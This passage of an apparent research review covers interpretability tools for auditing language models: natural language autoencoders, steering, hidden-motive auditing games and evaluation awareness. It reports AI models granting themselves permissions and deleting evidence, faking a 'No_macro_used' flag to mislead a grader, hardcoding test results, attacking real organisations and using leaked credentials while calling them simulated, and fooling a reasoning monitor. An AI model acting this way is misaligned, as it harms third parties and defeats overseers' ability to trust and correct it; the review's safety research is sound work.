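In 2026, researchers corrupted the warm start to test more directly how much it matters. They used Anthropic's published training code and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start, and then ran the usual reinforcement learning.

In the mildest version, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into its descriptions, and this also almost disappeared. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor leave less room for other words.

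Falsehoods related to the text were much harder to remove. In the main experiment, Claude worked out what a model would attend to in each passage, then wrote a related but false claim. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers later used Claude to judge what share of the NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

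| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended with almost the same FVE as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The control's claims also became much less plausible during training. Its final share of plausible claims is close to what Lek and colleagues found for the released Qwen NLA, where the text supported 7.4% of claims.

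One explanation is that a small part of each description accounts for most of the score. Descriptions usually end with a passage about the last word of the text, and Claude nearly always quoted that word correctly, even when everything else was false. In a side experiment, an NLA that learned only from these final passages reached an FVE of 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar result for the newer Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description reached an FVE of 0.64. A score in the range of the Claude NLAs therefore doesn't require insight into the model.

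The other possibility is that false statements are themselves informative. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about football, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the kind of falsehood. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

The researchers tested only one small, fairly old model and trained on 20,000 documents, while Anthropic used 100,000. Even their best NLA's claims were true much less often than those of the NLA for Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold at that scale. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA, which shows that FVE is a poor way to compare accuracy across models.

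### Identifying an activation without describing it

The false-description experiment concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check. It is harder to check claims about what the model is doing, and Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score can't support them. They imagine a description with two parts, first that the activation occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

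The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as it changed the reconstructed activation. A description can therefore identify an activation correctly but be wrong about its role. Several incompatible descriptions can pass the test, as with the circuits that all reproduce the same output.

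Intervention can separate these accounts, because they predict different effects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this by editing descriptions and turning the edits into steering vectors:

v = reconstruction of edited description − reconstruction of original description

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the line break referred to a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and added the resulting vector at that one token. This worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction instead had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

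The edited text contained "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The original behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

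Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identify something that influences the answer. They object to calling it a belief, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers could respond in the same way. The objection is fair, but the experiment still tests more than reconstruction does, because the edit would probably have failed if the description had been wrong about the activation's effect on the answer.

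They propose making such tests routine. An NLA would separate the part of each description that identifies the activation from the part about its role, and auditors would treat the second part as a hypothesis until an intervention supported it. Every description would also carry a warning giving the known rate of false claims about the text. But auditors most want to know about hidden aims and deception, and they usually have no independent way to confirm descriptions of these.

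Researchers can get around this by training the answer into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the data that had instilled it. With other tools, they found it in less than 3%. Evidently, descriptions can point to something important even if many of their details are false, though the auditors missed the motive in most attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included the individual habits but not the motive.

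### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can ignore useful information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with length 1. A description that narrows it to "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But right and left cancel, so for any guess u of length 1,

average of ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(average of h) · u = 2

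The average error is also 2 with no description at all, so the verbaliser gains nothing by writing "horizontal".

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the description "horizontal" to infer that the original pointed right. The verbaliser's reward now depends on how much its description helps the reconstructor at many levels of noise.

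| Target model | Training | Claims without support | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy | Behaviour prediction (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% | 0.749 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% | 0.824 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% | 0.848 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% | 0.736 |
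| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% | 0.696 |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims on all three models and kept most of the useful information. The gain comes largely from preventing the deterioration that standard training causes. Most claims were still unsupported, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either.

Bazzani and Mossing had a language model directly check the verbaliser's claims against the original text and some possible continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser became vague. It described a notice about a university's Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is hard to fault but not very informative. Limiting the check to a final 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate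 and only slightly vaguer. It also made the NLA less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations.

### Training the model to be readable

The NLA can't report details that the activation lacks, so Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead. During that model's training, small linear classifiers read one of its layers and predict chosen facts about the text, such as which words have appeared recently. Their errors become part of the model's own loss:

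total loss = loss on predicting text + w × loss of the classifiers

The weight w sets how strongly training favours keeping these facts readable. In the artificial setting, new NLAs trained on the resulting models described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. The model's loss on predicting text rose by only 0.001.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. New probes could detect 64 chosen words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in the ordinary model. But an NLA's mentions of words from the text were correct only 44% of the time, up from 6%. The verbaliser often failed to report information that was in the activations.

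Dingeto therefore recommends checking the NLA's claims with a probe. When an adversary edited descriptions to include falsehoods that barely affected the reconstruction score, a probe on the retrained model still distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The same probe did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

This protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance, so it loses one of the main attractions of NLAs. It also disappears within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers remain in place. The model may not use the readable information, since changing the activation at that layer barely affected its behaviour. For 64 words, any increase in the loss on predicting text was too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20.

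### Tests closer to auditing

Most of these repairs aim at more accurate descriptions, but an auditor also needs descriptions that answer questions about behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests of this on Qwen3-8B:

- One asks for facts that the model has trouble stating, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.
- Another asks why the model got a multiple-choice question wrong. A black square marks the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. The researchers remove that last mark to see whether it caused the error.
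- In the third, the model invents a result after a tool fails. The researchers check whether the descriptions mention the invention.

On the first test, Qwen was usually better at guessing facts about the author from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. This suggests that an NLA can bring out information that the model contains but can't readily output. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

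Bazzani and Mossing then gave the NLA activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and added the brief accuracy reward. Most scores improved, but the NLA became no better at recognising when the misleading mark had caused an error. Explaining why a model acted often requires knowing what it would have done with a different prompt, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about this. In a separate experiment they cite, several tools, including NLAs, gave no advantage over the transcript for predicting how edits to a prompt would change behaviour.

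Longer training didn't reliably improve the descriptions. All the tracked scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, the descriptions became worse at identifying a book's period and the method behind a math answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Training may replace information that matters to an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor more.

The compute required is another obstacle, since an NLA for a Claude model writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window of text before describing them. This made invented passages easier to detect, as long as the window was no longer than the passage. But in models that conceal a secret word, the word shows up mainly at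 the start of the answer, and wider windows made it harder to recover.

### Fine-tuned copies

Auditors often have to examine a fine-tuned version of a model, and training a new natural language autoencoder (NLA) for each version takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether an NLA trained on the original model still works on fine-tuned versions. They used 20 versions of each of four models, with every version fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it.

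| Model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

Reconstruction remained good except on Llama, where fine-tuning had moved the activations furthest. Even on Llama, the FVE stayed close to that of the original Qwen model. But the NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model changed more heavily by training on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

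Finding the secret word is a better test than reconstruction. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), unchanged natural language autoencoders (NLAs) named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions across 12 fine-tuned models. But the models' answers contain hints, so an NLA might recover the hints from the activation and guess the word from them, as a person reading the answers could.

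Blasi Núñez and colleagues largely rule this out. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token and gave the NLA the difference. This worked for most of the secret words, and it worked best at tokens before the user's message. The only text up to that point was formatting and a standard instruction to be helpful, which contained no hints. The words "book" and "song" were exceptions, because the NLAs often mentioned them for other models too.

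Further training on such differences made the Qwen NLA better at naming secret words it had not trained on, raising its success rate from 9.2% to 35.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

A single hidden word is easier to detect than a broad change in behaviour. The researchers also examined three versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that misbehaved more widely after being fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. An automated auditor tried to work out what the fine-tuning had done and was graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with NLA descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a simpler method that needs no training. With no internal access and only a few questions to each model, it averaged 1.80. The NLA descriptions mentioned subjects such as financial advice, but they nearly always opened with the genre and format of the text, and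 the auditor treated this as the main finding.

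## Reports from audits of frontier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pre-release audit for behaviour that nobody meant to train into the model. Automated agents put the model through staged scenarios and graded thousands of transcripts. Staff reported on their own pilot use, Anthropic analysed data from an external pilot whose users had opted in, and external testers ran their own checks. Interpretability had a smaller role, mainly in investigating particular behaviours.

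Developers don't publish the weights of frontier models, so outsiders can't examine the models' activations, and nearly all the direct evidence on how interpretability works for the most capable systems comes from developers' own reports. Most of these reports cover single cases in which nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can set up tests with a known answer by deliberately training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it, but these flaws are artificial and the models are usually weaker than frontier models.

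### Finding a hidden flaw

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same model was later used to test NLAs.

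The model's motive was to please reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study, which described 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. Some of the resulting habits were harmless, but others were harmful, such as not advising users to see a doctor. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its habits exploit errors in reward models.

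People can play this game only once, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful SAE may have been little more than a way to search the training data, so they trained their own SAE and NLA on generic text. The NLA produced the gain described earlier, from under 3% to 12–15%, while the SAE gave no reliable benefit.

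Two of the researchers' choices favoured the NLA. They trained it at a layer where earlier research had located features for reward-model bias, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't have that information. They also changed the grading rules so that an auditor could win by citing evidence from the model's internals that it recognised its habits as known biases. The rule is reasonable, but an NLA produces this kind of evidence more readily than the other tools.

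When the agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they did well and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from later training and looked mainly there. The NLA helped these agents.

*AuditBench* covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

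| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Choosing how the model's answers begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. They use a helper model, which writes many varied prompts and collects the results. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

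The five tools that used activations were two kinds of steering vector, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the same milder training that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. In the two groups with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The average gain over all four groups was about zero, largely because of honesty steering. The other four tools averaged a gain of about 3 points.

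The agents often used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the model continue raw text without a helper, they never tried it. One model had a hidden habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, so the agents followed false leads.

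A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better. In one case where the SAE helped, it raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, although an activation oracle detected the bias in 14 runs and two of the tools with helpers detected it in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so these flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-deployment methods can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but a model that hid its aims would be a harder test.

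### Odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the model answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to cause the switch. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language of the answer well before the answer began and almost never named any other foreign language.

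Because these references came before any plausible clue, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the training data. They thought some examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, which would teach a model to look for signs of the user's "real" language. They later found such examples.

This is the most convincing of the published cases because the final evidence, the malformed examples, exists whether or not the NLA's descriptions were faithful. Proving that these examples caused the switching would require retraining a model without them. The NLA suggested where to look, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they could have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle.

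In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91, active from the original question onwards, outweighed the features for 92 from the tool's output.

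The graph supports the account of the arithmetic but doesn't settle whether the model intended to deceive the user. Some NLA descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the mismatch rather than planning to hide it. They may be right, but the lack of earlier mentions is weak evidence because NLA descriptions often leave things out. In another test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the descriptions of the tokens next to that statement didn't mention testing.

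In another case also traced to the training data, the model kept writing 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working gave 24. The researchers had suspected mislabelled maths problems before they used the NLA.

### Unstated reasoning in Claude Mythos Preview

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead the task's grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader. Bazzani and Mossing describe a more serious case, in which an early version of the model found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

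In both cases, a reader could infer the motive from the transcript. Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false, and people who delete evidence usually want to avoid discovery. A verbaliser that recovered enough of the text from the activation could produce the same explanation. The descriptions are more informative when nothing in the text indicates an audience. Bazzani and Mossing report such cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the model appeared to reason about a grader although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The model may still only associate that kind of task with grading, which is different from writing to please a grader.

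*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that interpretability methods regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. To judge that evidence, readers also need to know how often the same representations are active during allowed behavior, such as explaining how fraud works.

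### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Anthropic first used steering to address this in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were also active on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The researchers suppressed such features. As Hua describes, they also steered the model with vectors built from contrasting prompts, such as ones that call a scenario fictional or real. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

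One explanation is that the ordinary tests had made the model look safer than it was, and another is that steering damaged the model. To tell these apart, researchers need control vectors of the same length that point in unrelated directions. These controls matter: at low strength in the medical study by Basu and colleagues, a random vector corrected as many missed hazards as the intended one. But random controls can't rule out every side effect. Suppressing "suspicious content" might make a model less wary of harmful requests in general, whether or not it recognises a test. The false confessions in *AuditBench* also came from a meaningful direction, not a random one.

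Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.5 and then for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, the vector was the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched prompt. The researchers subtracted it at every layer, at up to a tenth of the typical activation length. These changes accumulate because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers add. If neighbouring layers use similar directions, ten layers of steering at the maximum strength add up to a vector about as long as a typical activation.

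Suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested led to modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's two interpretations in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real deployment than it appears in tests, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of real attempts.

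Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran an NLA on real user traffic, including conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, and found few signs of evaluation awareness. If suspicion of a test were a normal part of recognising misuse, it should have appeared more often in that traffic. This counts somewhat against the more reassuring interpretation, although the NLA may have missed such suspicion.

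It is also uncertain whether the steering removed the awareness or only the mention of it. According to thezvi, the original audit found that steering had little effect on unstated awareness. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reanalysed the audit's transcripts with an NLA, stated and unstated awareness both fell steadily as steering increased. The decline was visible in only three of the nine evaluations, because the other six showed almost no awareness to begin with.

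The effect of this awareness on behaviour has varied among more recent models. *Overview*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, says that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of evaluation awareness, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in other recent models. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did and that its internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects on its behaviour so far but considers the trend worth watching closely.

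### Why nobody can check the model's belief

Anthropic reports NLA signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of real conversations on its chat service. These figures depend on the counting rule. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted it as showing awareness if even one description referred to a test. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 26% would mean that about 0.6% of descriptions referred to a test.

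Nobody can check such figures against what the model believed. Its written reasoning may leave the belief out. If a researcher asks afterwards, the model may work out a new answer from the transcript or answer dishonestly. Researchers could read the model's activations, but they would need other evidence of the belief to confirm that reading, which leads back to the same problem.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the NLA's readings changed too. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them. When the researchers made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven. The NLA therefore detects something related to testing, but its readings don't measure the model's confidence. On the blackmail test, they were lower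 than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested.

A model may also represent that it is being tested without this affecting what it does. For example, it might represent that a problem comes from a well-known benchmark and still answer as it otherwise would, just as a person can recognise a question from an old exam and answer it normally. Only an intervention can test whether the representation affects behaviour, and the interventions so far have had the side effects and ambiguities of steering.

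### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been instructed to attack fictional targets and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Because the models kept describing the internet as simulated, Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, withdrew that judgement and acknowledged that it should not have relied on the models' statements about what they believed.

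In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which people install Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that its environment was a simulation.

The clearest evidence against that explanation came from the model's behaviour. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of actions. The researchers also reran the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about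 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It abandoned that route to uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

Anthropic used NLAs and the template lens to look for internal evidence that might show whether the model knew its environment was real when it called it simulated. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, scores for words of doubt, such as "perhaps", were raised at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model described its environment as simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real.

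The NLA figure is hard to interpret without a comparison rate. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, but the NLA described the page as real. The page was real, and almost all ordinary text about Stripe concerns the real company, so the NLA could have called it real whatever the model had concluded.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation, in which the model invents reasons to continue. It asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could do harm. In 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers, the NLA repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these descriptions may only reflect the text, since the model was in fact arguing that it could continue.

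In another incident, an unreleased research model often said it would not attack real targets and then carried on, usually arguing that its targets were simulated. The NLA showed signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers and no reliable signs in answers where the model agreed to stop. But the model agreed to stop in only 15 answers to that particular question. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group that small would show no signs about half the time by chance. The comparison is stronger if it also included answers to other questions.

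Anthropic says the internal evidence on Mythos 5 is inconclusive on its own but weakly suggests that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems fair. Its researchers trusted the written reasoning and follow-up answers more, mainly because they had more experience interpreting them. They still couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 had deceived itself or had knowingly carried on.

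Written reasoning can also mislead an audit. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because claims about a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the others as harmless. Removing the reasoning raised the rate to about 50%, an improvement that required no access to activations.

### What the audits missed

Before release, the system card for Mythos 5 described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the task in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

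Anthropic says it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. An interpretability tool could not have filled this gap alone, because it reads activations only from situations that someone has set up. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

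### What outsiders can check

Developers decide which cases to investigate and which to publish, and they rarely report attempts that found nothing. Even in the hidden-motive game, auditors with an NLA and no training data failed at least 85% of the time. If real investigations fail at a similar rate, the published cases are a small and favourable sample. A count of every behaviour a team examined with each tool, including those it couldn't explain, would be more informative than another published success.

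Developers give outside reviewers some access, but set the terms. METR, an AI evaluation group, saw unredacted internal material when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, but could not publish the responses to its checklist of key assumptions. For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and access to staff for an initial eight weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time.

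Anthropic has published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can read Mythos 5's reasoning and show the evidence to other models. Repeating the NLA and template lens measurements would require the model's activations, which the transcript doesn't contain.

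## Comparisons across model sizes

Developers of open models often release the same model in several sizes, so anyone can run the same test on each and see whether a failure shrinks as size increases. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on which failures persist in more capable models, but very few of them vary only the size.

### Size and capability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its capability depends on its size, but also on its architecture, training text and the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. Models of different sizes within one family usually come from separate training runs, and the training methods and data can differ between runs.

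In Ying and colleagues' tests of truthfulness probes, chat training lowered scores on sycophantic lies far more than a ninefold difference in model size changed them.

The NLA for Opus 4.6 rebuilt activations less accurately than the NLAs for two Haiku models, and newer Claude models mention tests more often than older ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of either difference comes from size, because Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes.

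### Steering strength and model size

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built a steering vector from multiple-choice questions about harmful requests, where one answer refuses and the other complies. They then added the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much the model's choices changed. The largest effect fell as the models grew, and they fitted a curve to it, with x in billions of parameters:

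y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

For the three models, this gives

7 billion: 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.053 ≈ 0.21
13 billion: 0.081 + 2.4 × 0.0043 ≈ 0.09
70 billion: 0.081 + almost nothing ≈ 0.08

The curve has three adjustable numbers, and the study has only three models. A curve of this form can fit any three points exactly if their decline levels off, so a good fit isn't evidence that the relationship is exponential. Nearly all of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. If y is a change in probability, the curve also gives impossible values above 1 for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters.

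The researchers suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. But refusal is an unusual behaviour to test this on. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it, probably because chat training had already made the models refuse most harmful requests. The researchers also based the vector's length on the average difference between paired activations, without accounting for the length of the activations they added it to.

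Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show how much the choice of steering strength matters. They audited 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, using directions for concepts such as Paris. When they used the same multiplier and relative layer in every model, a common method, steering seemed to get stronger with size across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the opposite of the Llama 2 result.

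However, the same multiplier is a different intervention in each model. The added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no steady relationship to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore defined strength relative to the activation:

h ← h + c‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

With c = 0.5, the added vector is always half as long as the activation. The best layer and strength for each model were chosen on some of the 24 concepts, and the effect was measured on the others. For Paris, the effect was how much its direction raised the log-probability of words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo. A concept passed if its own direction worked, the opposing concept's direction had the reverse effect, and random directions had no effect.

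| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, same setting for all | Concepts passing, setting chosen per model | Average effect, setting chosen per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With settings chosen for each model, the steering effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. That interval reflects only the variation between concepts. A regression that treats the five models as five observations gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3, wide enough for the effect to double or vanish over this range of sizes. The audit is therefore good evidence against the rising trend but weak evidence that the effect stays constant, and Wu, Zhao and Chen themselves call the test underpowered.

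The false trend came from the choice of measure as well as from raw strength. With a fixed multiplier and layer, the trend was no longer significant once the researchers compared the target words with control words instead of tracking the probability of a single token.

Steering still worked in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but perhaps less well. In the Llama models, the effect was 11.0 at 8 billion parameters and 4.5 at 70 billion. In Qwen3, it dropped from 13.1 at 14 billion to 4.9 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it rose slightly, from 21.0 at 9 billion to 22.9 at 27 billion. The researchers tried fewer settings on the large models, so they may have missed the best steering strength for some of them. They also used lower numerical precision to fit the large models into memory, but this made little difference when they checked it on the 32-billion-parameter model.

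Evidence from the Pythia models seems to favour larger models. Billa counted 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in the smallest model and 9 of 23 in the largest. But "steerable" here means that the logit lens got the right answer on more than 10% of prompts at some layer, which is Billa's predictor of success and not a measurement of it. The measured effects follow a different pattern:

| Pythia model | Concepts predicted to be steerable | Measured rise in target token's probability |
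|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
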